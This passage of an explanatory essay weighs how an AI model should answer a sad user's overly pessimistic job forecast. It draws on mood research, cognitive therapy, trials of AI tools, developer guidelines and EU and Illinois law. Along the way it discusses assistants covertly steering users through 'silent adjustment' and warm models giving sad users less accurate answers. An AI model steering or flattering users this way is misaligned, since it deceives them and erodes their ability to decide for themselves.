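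Mood helps most when outcomes share a cause or when a change is likely to continue. Rejections from ten local firms may all reflect the same weak market, so it makes sense for the accountant to expect less of the eleventh. Mood misleads when neither is true, or when it comes from something unrelated. In one experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on an unrelated wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among participants who reported being emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the second set and losers preferred the first.

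The theory gives the assistant a reason not to dismiss the accountant's gloom, but it doesn't support the 90% estimate. On this account, mood tracks results relative to expectations, so an accountant who hoped for five offers and received two might feel low despite excellent prospects. Someone who has already lowered an estimate because of ten rejections would also be double counting if they lowered it again because the rejections were depressing. The founder's elation is similarly weak evidence, because one large customer is a pleasant surprise that doesn't yet establish a trend.

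### Authority over one's own feelings

The accountant might also deny being in a low mood and say, "I'm not sad, I'm being realistic." Kim (2026), in *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, uses the term "affective sovereignty" for a person's right to remain the final interpreter of their own emotions. Kim recalls a job candidate whom an automated video-interview system had scored low on enthusiasm. The candidate had been nervous, and restraint was a sign of respect in her culture, but she could not contest the score.

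Kim proposes protecting this right in software by penalizing a system for contradicting what users say they feel. When the system is uncertain, it asks the user. In simulations, the design cut the rate of contradictions from 32.4% to 14.1%, though the system handed about 70% of decisions back to the user. Kim had not yet tested it with people. In *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, Kim describes the same measure differently, as how often a system interprets a user's emotion before the user does. On that definition, "you sound very low tonight" would count against the assistant even if it were true. Kim is concerned that a chatbot that names a feeling may cut short the user's own search for the right word, which can help people manage the feeling.

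Affective sovereignty is a good reason for the assistant to phrase any remark about mood as a question, and to drop it if the accountant says no. It doesn't give the accountant special authority over the 90% estimate, which is a claim about employers. People are also often wrong about whether a feeling has influenced an estimate, as Pham concluded. An accountant who says "I'm sad, but it isn't affecting my judgment" is therefore a better authority on the sadness than on its effect. Kim doesn't claim that people are infallible even about their feelings. *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* (2026) allows a reliable system to ask or warn, as long as its reading of the person's feelings doesn't automatically overrule the person's own.

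Some researchers hope that AI systems will tell people things they had not noticed about themselves. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers users' motives from records of what they do. Its inferences scored higher than an earlier method's for depth (1.17 compared with −0.37, on a scale from −3 to 3) but lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). In a test, an assistant based on these inferences observed each of 12 participants' computer use for at least four days. An assistant that has read only one midnight message from the accountant has far less evidence.

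### Losing the habit of judging

Repeated correction might also weaken people's own judgment. Feinberg warned that adults whom the state treats as children will in time become like children. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) makes a related argument about AI advice, dividing autonomy into competence, the abilities needed to decide well, and authenticity, which means that a person's values are their own. AI advice threatens competence partly because, unlike a broken shovel, it usually gives no sign when it is failing. For example, a user who is told "your chances are nearer 30%" can't tell from that sentence whether the assistant used the right survey.

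They also review evidence that people who rely on such systems can lose skill or confidence. Doctors who had used diagnostic aids became less confident in their own diagnoses. Students wrote better comments on each other's work with AI prompts, but did worse when researchers took the prompts away. An accountant who hears every few days that a feeling of certainty is just a mood might similarly stop trusting that feeling even when it is right.

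None of these examples involves people forecasting their own lives, and the student study followed its participants only briefly. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that losing a skill can be harmless if the person does better overall with the tool, although they worry more about decision-making than about coding or mental arithmetic. An assistant that accepted every estimate would not give the accountant practice in judging probabilities either. The argument counts most against giving a replacement number without an explanation, because the accountant can only accept or reject it. If the assistant explains where the 30% comes from and which facts would change it, the accountant can check the reasoning and reuse it.

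## The case for helping the user re-estimate, as clinicians do

Therapists who treat depression often hear forecasts like the accountant's. Many help the patient test the number instead of disputing or accepting it. Supporters of guided re-estimation want an assistant to do the same. The assistant could then question the 90% without knowing the true chance, and the accountant would supply the facts only the accountant has.

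### Beck's theory and collaborative empiricism

The method comes from cognitive therapy, which the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Beck thought that depressed people hold negative views of themselves, the world and the future. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* summarizes his theory that these views belong to lasting patterns of belief. In this theory, when a stressful event activates these patterns, negative thoughts and depressive symptoms follow. A layoff might activate an old belief in the accountant, such as "I'm not good enough". The thought "I'll still be out of work in a year" might then come to mind without any reasoning.

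Such a forecast can be partly self-fulfilling. If the accountant expects every application to fail and so sends three a month instead of fifteen, a year without work becomes more likely.

But a therapist can't assume that the forecast is wrong. Some patients will stay out of work, and it is an empirical question whether depressed people's forecasts are too pessimistic on average. Beck and his colleagues dealt with this uncertainty through "collaborative empiricism," in which the therapist and patient treat a belief as a hypothesis, agree on what evidence would bear on it, and examine that evidence together. The patient supplies most of the facts and decides what to conclude from them.

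### Testing the 90%

Cognitive therapists often use a worksheet called a thought record. The psychologist Christine Padesky designed a well-known version with seven columns, as Padesky (2019) recalls in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*. Patients write down the situation, their mood, the thought, the evidence for it, the evidence against it and a more balanced thought, and then rate their mood again. Because patients name the mood themselves, nobody else can misdescribe it. A version for the accountant's estimate might look like this:

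| Step | What the accountant writes |
|---|---|
| Prediction | A year from today I will have no paid work of 20 hours a week or more: 90% |
| Evidence for | Forty applications and no interviews. Only two accounting firms in town. |
| Evidence against | Two of the five people laid off with me have jobs. I have applied only for permanent posts at my old level. In a national survey, about 65% of managers and professionals were working again. |
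| Other outcomes | Temporary work in tax season, remote bookkeeping, a job in the next city, a job at lower pay |
| New estimate | 60% |
| Check | Apply for ten temporary or remote jobs this month and count the interviews |

The prediction has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. "I'll be out of work" leaves unclear whether ten hours of bookkeeping a week would count as work.

If the assistant starts with the evidence for the belief, the accountant doesn't have to defend it. The assistant can still ask which items are facts and which are inferences. "Forty applications and no interviews" is a fact, while "they don't want anyone my age" is an inference, though possibly a correct one. The survey figure is one item of evidence, and the accountant decides how much weight to give it.

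Listing other outcomes helps someone who can picture only one future, but it can also bias their estimate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked people how likely it was that a randomly selected death had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other participants judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. Listing the ways to find work may therefore lower the accountant's estimate even if 90% was right. A fair assistant would also ask how the search could fail, for instance because of a recession or an illness in the family.

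The new estimate of 60% is still well above what the survey suggests and above the 50% break-even point for cashing out the pension. So the accountant can follow every step honestly and still reach a different answer than the assistant would have.

A year is too long to wait for the result, so the last step uses a smaller prediction. Suppose the accountant thinks the market for temporary and remote work is equally likely to be nearly closed, with 2% of applications leading to an interview, or fairly normal, with 10%. If ten applications bring no interview, the chance that the market is nearly closed rises from 50% to 70%. If they bring at least one, it falls to 22%. The accountant can probably put off the pension decision for a month to find out.

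Therapists call such tests behavioral experiments. Padesky gives the example of depressed clients who say they have no energy to do anything. The therapist asks for an energy rating from 0 to 100, walks with the client to look at a poster and then out of the window, and asks for a second rating. A higher rating suggests that activity can raise energy, and an unchanged one suggests that activity is possible even with little energy. If the rating falls, the therapist and client try to work out why.

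The best method may depend on the user's mood. Padesky's self-help workbook directs depressed readers to thought records but has anxious readers skip ahead to experiments. An anxious user might therefore gain less than a sad one from listing evidence.

### Why therapists avoid arguing and reassuring

Therapists call this style of inquiry Socratic questioning. In a 1993 lecture, Padesky argued that it should guide discovery, although many cognitive therapists were then teaching it as a way to change patients' minds. Padesky described a depressed man, Stuart, who called himself "a complete failure in every way". One therapist reminded Stuart of his successes. Another helped him work out that he wanted to talk and laugh with his children more, and he agreed to try that in the coming week.

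Arguing with Stuart would lead him to defend the claim that he is a failure, and the accountant could similarly end up collecting reasons for the 90%. *Crisp* (2025), which proposes a way to generate supportive dialogues with AI, also notes that people may find it preachy or coercive, and resist, when a system simply gives them a more positive version of their thought. It proposes working through the thought over several turns instead.

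Padesky also advises therapists to repeat clients' exact words in summaries, which an assistant can easily do. If the accountant writes "I had a tough week" and the assistant replies that the week sounds challenging, the accountant has to stop and consider whether "challenging" is right, and may wonder whether the assistant doubts their ability to cope.

Blanket reassurance such as "You'll be fine, people with your experience always find something" may be false, and it gives the accountant no way to judge the next worry. In 1986, Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick described how reassurance can sustain anxiety about health, and compared seeking it to the checking rituals of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Reassurance relieves the doubt for a while. When the doubt returns, the person asks again because asking helped before, and never finds out that it might have faded without an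 answer.

One encouraging reply does no such harm. The risk comes from repetition, which a chatbot makes easy because it will keep answering the same question every night, long after a spouse would be fed up with it. By the fifth night, even an accurate re-employment rate may serve mainly as reassurance. If the assistant has a record of the earlier conversation, it could remind the accountant of the 60% and ask what has changed since.

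### Does the questioning help?

The clearest evidence comes from Braun and colleagues (2015), who studied 55 depressed adults in cognitive therapy. Observers rated how much the therapist used Socratic questioning in each of the first three sessions. When a therapist used one standard deviation more than usual with a patient, that patient scored about 1.5 points lower on a 63-point depression scale at the next session. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for patients' ratings of their bond with the therapist.

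Braun and colleagues compared different sessions with the same patient, so stable differences between patients can't explain the result. But therapists may ask more questions in sessions that are already going well, and 1.5 points is a small change.

People with forecasts like the accountant's may benefit most. Another analysis of 55 depressed patients, *Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning* (Vittorio, Braun and colleagues, 2021), found that questioning predicted more improvement in patients who were more pessimistic about future events in their lives, though this effect was also small. *Using Socratic questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction* (Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that questioning reduces symptoms by changing how patients think.

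Socratic questioning is widely taught, but research on it remains thin. A 2015 review, *The Socratic Method in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, found no direct evidence that it benefits patients. A later review, *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), concluded that it reduces depression from one session to the next, but found no research on how patients are doing when therapy ends.

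An older experiment raised a more basic doubt about whether working on patients' thoughts adds to the benefit of treatment. In *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*, Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments. The first was only behavioral activation, which means helping patients become more active. The second added skills for changing negative thoughts, and the third was full cognitive therapy, which also addresses deeper beliefs. The researchers found no evidence that the full treatment worked better than either of the others, at the end of treatment or six months later, even though the therapists favored it. Jacobson and colleagues later reported that behavioral activation also prevented relapse over two years as well as the full treatment did.

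Behavioral activation changed patients' negative thinking as much as the full treatment did. So the accountant's estimate might fall just as far if the assistant skipped the thought record and helped with the next ten applications.

With 150 patients in three groups, though, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from working on thoughts. *Efficacy and moderators of cognitive therapy versus behavioural activation for adults* makes this criticism, but notes that a later, larger trial also found behavioral activation no worse than cognitive therapy. In *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, Rehm (2009) argues that the 1996 results do not necessarily mean activation is the essential ingredient.

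These results are less relevant to the assistant than they may seem, because the researchers were trying to relieve depression, not improve forecasts. Applying for jobs may lift the accountant's mood without helping with tonight's pension decision. A patient could also feel better after abandoning a gloomy forecast that was right, and the researchers would count this as a success.

### Trials of AI tools

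AI models can ask these questions, though they may need training to do it often. In *The Art of Socratic Inquiry*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of Socratic questions. They found that the trained models asked more questions and explored problems more deeply, whereas earlier models had mostly offered comfort.

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of different replies in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*. Their 389 participants, mostly Chinese-speaking students, each read about an ordinary setback, such as a friend not answering a message, and a negative thought about it, such as "The other person may not care about me". They rated how believable the thought was and how bad they would feel, both on seven-point scales. They then read one of four kinds of feedback, drafted by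 an AI model and edited by the researchers, and repeated both ratings.

| Feedback | Fall in belief in the negative thought | Fall in negative feelings | How preachy or pressuring it felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 0.29 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| Empathy | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.67 |
| Socratic questions | 0.77 | 0.51 | 3.41 |
| Empathy, then questions | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.84 |

Questions alone weakened participants' belief in the negative thought more than empathy alone did, but participants found them the most preachy. Putting a few words of empathy before the questions removed most of that reaction and weakened the belief most. Participants who read this combined version also wrote the best alternative thoughts, according to coders who did not know which feedback each person had read.

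Padesky cites an experiment that seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding on preachiness. People who watched a video of a therapist treating panic disorder preferred the Socratic version to one in which the therapist explained things. But that therapist waited for answers, while Liu and colleagues' participants read a single block of text containing questions they could not answer. The accountant may react just as poorly to an assistant that sends five questions at once.

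Liu and colleagues' experiment also can't show that anyone's judgment became more accurate. The setbacks were imaginary, so nobody could say whether the friend had stopped caring. The negative thoughts were designed to go beyond the evidence, so the researchers could treat any loss of belief as progress. A proper test of guided re-estimation would have included some well-founded negative thoughts, to see whether participants still believed those afterward.

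Researchers have also tried AI tools over longer periods. *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* (Held, 2025) tested a tool that leads users through Socratic dialogue. Over four weeks, 61 adults used it about seven times each and reported small to moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and other symptoms. Some complained of repetitive questions. The study had no randomly assigned comparison group, so we can't tell how many participants would have improved without the tool.

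In a randomized trial of distressed university students, those who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety after 12 weeks than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The investigators, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, still think such a tool probably works best as an addition to other care or as an early intervention. The trial tested a whole platform, so it does not show how much any questioning contributed. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes a similar gap in a study of an earlier chatbot. Users' distorted thinking and depression improved together, but the researchers did not formally test whether one caused the other.

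### When a depressed patient refuses treatment

Doctors sometimes have to decide whether to give a patient's hopeless forecast any weight. If a depressed patient refuses treatment because "it won't work for me", the doctor must judge whether the patient has capacity, meaning the ability to make this particular decision.

Depression alone does not remove mental capacity. The law in England and Wales presumes that adults have it. *Concepts of mental capacity for patients requesting assisted suicide* quotes an expert who said that major depression "does not automatically mean you lack capacity" but is very likely to influence a decision. *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* reports that just over 30% of a group of depressed patients were impaired on at least one part of a standard capacity test.

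*Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* sets out a widely used model that requires four abilities. Patients must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for their own situation, and reason with it. Hopelessness seems most likely to affect appreciation. A patient may understand that most people improve on a drug but be unable to believe that this applies to them. The accountant who accepts the survey but expects to be an exception is in a similar position, and both may have good reasons for their doubt.

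Psychiatrists find these cases hard. In interviews for *Difficult Capacity Cases*, they discussed patients such as an older person with kidney disease who wants to stop dialysis. They said they ask whether the choice seems understandable given the patient's quality of life, how long the patient has had this outlook, and whether treatment might change it. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* covers a stronger view, held by some ethicists, that depression can undermine capacity by making patients give too little weight to good outcomes, even when they understand the facts.

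Before overriding a patient, a doctor can also offer more help with the decision. *Supported Decision Making in the Prevention of Compulsory Interventions* recommends telling severely depressed patients about the prognosis for depression, which is mostly good, and the available treatments. So even with people this ill, the recommended first step is close to an evidence-only answer.

Nobody has assessed the accountant, who may just be having a bad night. If a diagnosis of major depression does not entitle a doctor to override a patient's decision, a gloomy message gives an assistant much less reason to withhold information about the pension or take over the decision. The assistant can question the 90% estimate without assessing the accountant's capacity to decide, because the accountant still makes the decision.

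### Boosts

People who aren't patients can also learn to question their own forecasts. In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff use the term "boost" for an intervention that needs a person's cooperation and, unlike a nudge, builds their skill at judging. One example is teaching people to restate percentages as counts of people.

An assistant could do this with the accountant by asking, "Of 100 accountants who lost their jobs the same week as you, how many would still be looking in a year? What makes your case different from theirs?" The accountant could then ask the same two questions about a medical risk or a house sale without the assistant. This partly answers the worry that people who rely on AI advice will lose the habit of judging for themselves.

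Cognitive therapy may work partly as a boost. The psychologists Jacques Barber and Robert DeRubeis distinguished three ways it could help: by changing patients' underlying beliefs, by making those beliefs less active for a while, or by teaching patients skills for dealing with negative thoughts when they return. If the last explanation is right, patients can also use those skills on forecasts they never mention to the therapist.

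But boosts take effort, and the accountant is tired and asked about a pension. Someone who has to decide by tomorrow may be better off getting a plain answer tonight and learning how to re-estimate another time.

### Differences between a patient and a user

Unlike patients in cognitive therapy, the accountant hasn't agreed to let someone question their thoughts. The assistant can partly fix this by asking, "Do you want to go through where the 90% comes from, or just look at the pension rules?" If the accountant chooses the rules, the assistant should drop the guided re-estimation. It can still mention the re-employment rate once, because that doesn't require the accountant to examine anything.

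A therapist has also taken a history and will see the patient again. If the ten applications bring no interviews, the therapist can help the patient make sense of that the following week. The accountant may close the chat and never return, and a failed test could seem to confirm their worst fears. So an assistant should suggest only tests that would be bearable and informative if they went badly, and should say in advance what a bad result would and wouldn't show. For instance, it could explain that ten applications without an interview would be quite likely even in a normal market.

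Clinicians and AI advisors also differ in skill. Padesky cites research that found Socratic questioning to be among the hardest parts of cognitive therapy to learn. Some of the skill, such as giving a warm smile or staying silent for a long time while the patient thinks, also depends on being in the room.

Nearly all the evidence concerns people who are too negative. The steps would work just as well for the founder, who could write down the 95%, list reasons for and against it, and check how many more customers sign in the next month. But depressed patients usually want to feel better, which gives them a reason to examine a gloomy forecast. The founder has no such reason and may feel that an advisor asking the same questions is trying to spoil the news.

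### Leading questions

Critics can object that guided re-estimation is correction in disguise, because the assistant already thinks 90% is too high and asks questions until the accountant agrees. Therapists have disagreed about this too. In *Unresolved issues regarding the research and practice of cognitive behavior therapy*, Kazantzis, Fairburn and colleagues asked a panel of experts whether Socratic questioning is meant to give patients information, correct their thoughts or dispute them. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy warns of "provided discovery", a common mistake in which the therapist tries to tell clients what they should conclude.

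An advisor that asks "Don't you think you're being a bit hard on yourself?" is correcting the user. Asking "What makes it 90% and not 60%?" is more open, though it still hints at a lower number. It would be more neutral to ask what would raise the estimate and what would lower it.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate. His example is a food delivery app that asks hurried customers whether they have seen what is most popular in their area. The question may make them choose out of a fear of missing out, a reason they would reject if they stopped to think. Koralus argues that a question leaves people in charge of their own views if it helps them reach judgments they would still hold after further questions. For this to happen, the questioner must also be trying to find the truth.

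By that standard, the assistant must be willing to agree with the accountant. If the accountant explains that both local firms are closing and that caring for a parent rules out moving or working full time, the assistant should raise its own estimate. An assistant that kept asking until it heard a lower number would not meet the standard, nor would one that scrutinized the accountant's 90% but not the founder's 95%.

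If the assistant has good reason to think that 90% is far too high but only asks open questions, it resembles the friend in recruitment who kept quiet. The honest course is to give the survey figure and ask how the accountant's situation differs. The accountant then works out less of the answer independently, and the figure may pull their estimate towards it. The assistant can limit that pull by asking for the accountant's own evidence before giving the figure.

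## What developers' guidelines and the law say

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how the company wants the models behind ChatGPT to behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which it also uses in training. Both documents take positions on honesty, flattery and respect for users' choices, which all bear on this dispute. But neither the constitution nor the 2025 version of the Model Spec has a rule about ordinary gloomy or rosy forecasts, so applying them to the accountant takes some interpretation.

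Developers' guidelines are also statements of intent. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually aims the Spec at behavior up to three months ahead of its current models, which don't yet fully follow it.

### How the Model Spec changed

OpenAI at first leaned towards leaving beliefs to the user. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) included the default rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and asked the model to "inform, not influence". In its example, a user says the Earth is flat and the model mentions the scientific consensus. When the user insists, the model replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI asked for feedback on this rule in particular because it raised the question of how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

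In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) kept the example but changed the last reply. The model now repeats that the user's view contradicts the scientific consensus before adding that it isn't there to persuade. An assistant following this example would give the accountant the re-employment figures. If the accountant stuck to 90%, the assistant would briefly restate its disagreement and move on to the pension.

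According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, another update to the Spec on August 18, 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The note doesn't explain the change. Any such rule would be hard to apply to the accountant's 90% estimate, because nobody can show that it is false and forty unanswered applications give it some support.

A larger revision followed on October 29. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes a new principle on helping users reach their own understanding and decisions. Constantin's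 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 rules and examples are therefore still a useful guide to OpenAI's thinking, though the company may have reworded or removed some of them.

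### Disagreeing about the facts

OpenAI lets a user's mood change the assistant's tone but not its facts. Users can shift the tone just by how they write, but only an explicit instruction can override a default such as truthfulness. OpenAI says such defaults shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". Under the 2025 rule against sycophancy, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models would break that rule, because they made more mistakes with sad users. But if an accountant writes "please don't argue with me about the odds", that is an explicit instruction, and the assistant can leave the subject alone.

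Without such an instruction, keeping quiet may count as lying. OpenAI defined a lie of omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The re-employment figures probably qualify, because they could change the decision about the pension. An assistant that knew the figures but only drew up a budget for a year without pay would be hard to defend under the rule.

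The rule applies less strongly when nothing depends on the estimate. In an OpenAI example of condescension, a user calls Massachusetts their favorite state and the assistant replies that it is really a commonwealth. A user who says "I'll probably never work again" while asking for help with a cover letter may find a correction just as unwelcome.

OpenAI is stricter about false comfort. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI treats "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a lie told to reduce the user's anxiety. In the preferred reply, the assistant says it can't predict her response and offers to talk about how people rebuild trust. By that standard, an assistant can't promise the accountant that something will turn up. A separate rule for conversations about mental health prohibits "unrealistic reassurances".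 But declining to predict would be a poor answer to the accountant because, unlike one girlfriend's forgiveness, unemployment has a useful base rate.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets a similar standard. Claude may not tell white lies or deliberately create false impressions through technically true statements or "selective framings". It asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude can choose what to emphasize and put bad news kindly, but by default it should volunteer relevant information. So it could begin with the encouraging figure for managers and professionals, but if the accountant is over 55, it should also mention the lower rate for that age group.

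Anthropic asks Claude to express calibrated confidence. In 2025, OpenAI told its assistant to express uncertainty in ordinary words and to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. Under that rule, the assistant can report that about 65% of people in a survey were working again, but it shouldn't volunteer "I'd put your own chance nearer 30%". But nobody can check whether an assistant is calibrated if it only says "probably lower than you think".

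OpenAI also had a rule that the assistant should answer financial questions with information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. When a user asks whether to buy a particular stock, the assistant offers to set out the case for and against. That would suit the founder, because someone who gives a company a 95% chance may not have spent much time on the case against it. "Leave the pension alone" would be too definite under the same rule, even if the advice is good.

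### Remarks about the user's mood

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec discourages personal observations that the user hasn't asked for. In one example, a student wants help with algebra while a television is on in the background, and the assistant should help without suggesting that the student turn the television off. Telling the accountant that a low mood may lie behind the 90% is a more intrusive observation of the same kind. Another rule warns against "diagnosing" users. Both rules are guidelines, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, so context can override them. If the accountant writes "I'm so low I can't think straight", a reply about mood is no longer unprompted.

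An assistant can acknowledge a user's feelings without blaming an estimate on them. OpenAI told assistants to begin conversations about mental health by acknowledging the user's feelings. "I'm sorry, that sounds like a hard few weeks" does this without suggesting that the accountant's judgment is impaired.

OpenAI has stricter rules for possible delusions and mania, which neither users nor developers can switch off. The assistant should affirm the user's emotional experience "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. In one example, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep, feels closer to universal truths, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. In the preferred reply, the assistant acknowledges the energy, points out the lack of sleep, and says that the user may be making a big decision impulsively. It suggests rest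 and a talk with a professional or a loved one. As well as flagging the concern, the assistant withholds the flight search that the user wanted.

The founder is also elated and about to spend a lot of money, but a large customer really has signed, and the founder hasn't mentioned sleepless nights or universal truths. OpenAI treats ordinary joy very differently. When a user announces that they have gotten into law school, the assistant should share the excitement, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to ask whether they feel ready for so much work. The assistant can therefore congratulate the founder warmly. But unlike the future law student, the founder is asking for advice on whether to bet the family savings on a forecast, so the assistant also has to address the 95% estimate.

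The accountant is more like a user who feels like giving up on people and is thinking of not talking to any friends anymore because "they never understand me anyway". In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant sympathizes and says a short break can be okay, but talking to nobody might leave the user lonelier. It adds that friends who don't understand right away may still care, and asks whether the user has thought about telling them how they feel. The assistant disputes the user's gloomy generalization without attributing it to mood.

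That example illustrates a rule about protecting users' ties to other people, though, so accuracy isn't the main reason for the reply. OpenAI's example of a bad reply agrees that people let you down and encourages the user to rely on the assistant instead. The example is better evidence of how OpenAI wants an assistant to disagree with a sad user than of when it should.

The rule on ungrounded beliefs doesn't settle the accountant's case either. A 90% forecast is not a delusion, and even if it were ungrounded, the rule would forbid the assistant to endorse it but wouldn't require the assistant to correct it.

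OpenAI does use guided questions in a much more serious case, in which a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts but shows no distress. The assistant asks whether there have been times when the newscasters didn't mention anything related to what the user was thinking, and suggests exploring both sides. If the user is distressed, OpenAI marks the same reply down for failing to respond to the distress. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a few words of empathy made questions feel less preachy, which is a practical reason to show the accountant empathy too.

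### Steering without telling

OpenAI's rules most clearly discourage silent adjustment. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by concealing relevant facts or by "selective emphasis". A developer could object that sparing the accountant a costly mistake serves the accountant's agenda, not the assistant's. That objection is harder to make under the 2026 version. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines their agency and risks paternalism.

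The example there is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Similarly, if an assistant suspects that the accountant will regret cashing out the pension once the low mood lifts, it can say so, but it shouldn't write a plan that assumes the accountant has already accepted a lower estimate.

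In an older example with the same pattern, a user who is furious about missing promotions plans to quit the next day and wants a resignation letter. Before drafting it, the assistant recalls that the user has been saving for a home and suggests other courses of action, without mentioning the anger. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect the user's decision. If the founder has talked about keeping a year's expenses in reserve, an assistant that remembers this could bring it up in the same way.

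Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It also suggests that Claude check whether it would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. To pass this test, an assistant that had told the accountant to plan for four or five months without pay would have to be willing to add, "I used a lower figure than yours because you sounded sad," which most accountants would be unhappy to learn afterwards.

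Under the constitution, Claude should also care about people's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make their own decisions. When a legal activity is dangerous only to the person who chooses it, Claude should generally favor that person's autonomy. This supports warning the accountant and then helping them withdraw the money. The principle applies less clearly to the founder, whose spouse and children would also lose their savings.

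On this reading, the two documents treat the five replies to the accountant as follows:

| Reply | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the 90% as given | Hard to justify if the assistant has evidence that could change the decision, unless the accountant asks it not to argue | Permits it if Claude doesn't imply agreement or hold back facts the accountant would want |
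| Evidence-only answer | Close to a requirement | Expects it by default |
| Guided re-estimation | Permits it, and the 2026 emphasis on agency favors it | Permits it if the questions are honest |
| Flagging | Discourages it unless the user raises the subject or shows signs of mania | Permits it if it is honest and not condescending |
| Silent adjustment | Forbids it | Forbids it |

The entries for the founder would be much the same, since neither company makes accuracy depend on whether the news is good or bad.

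Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the 2026 Spec because many of its new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The older examples have this weakness too, since the Earth is plainly not flat and the sleepless traveler shows prominent signs of mania. OpenAI could give clearer guidance by adding an example in which a sad user's forecast is probably too pessimistic but might be right.

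### Manipulation and emotion recognition in European law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must materially distort someone's behavior, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

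An evidence-only answer falls well outside the ban, because it helps the accountant make an informed decision. Silent adjustment comes closer, because it hides a judgment that the accountant would want to know about. But if it only stops the accountant from wasting $15,000, it causes no significant harm, and the ban would probably not apply. The law therefore permits some well-meant steering that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid. An assistant that deliberately heightened the founder's elation to sell a risky investment would be much more likely to break the law.

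The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. A passing mood isn't on that list, so the accountant has no protection under this ban for being sad. They could have some for being out of work, since long unemployment or heavy debt might count as an economic situation.

A separate ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. It largely doesn't apply to typed conversations, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interpreted this definition to exclude analyzing the sentiment of written text, because the words aren't biometric data, but to include inferring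 emotion from the way someone types.

So these rules don't apply when an assistant infers from the accountant's words that the accountant is sad. An employer's voice assistant that inferred the same thing from an employee's tone could be illegal. The legal difference comes from the kind of data and the setting, not from whether the inference is correct or what the assistant does with it.

### Therapy laws and professional guidance

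The US rules closest to the accountant's case are state laws on AI therapy. Illinois passed one of the strictest in August 2025. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states.

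The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. Quoting employment statistics to a person deciding about a pension doesn't fit that definition. A single remark that mood may be affecting the person's judgment probably doesn't either, but telling the accountant "this is depression talking" would be close to a diagnosis.

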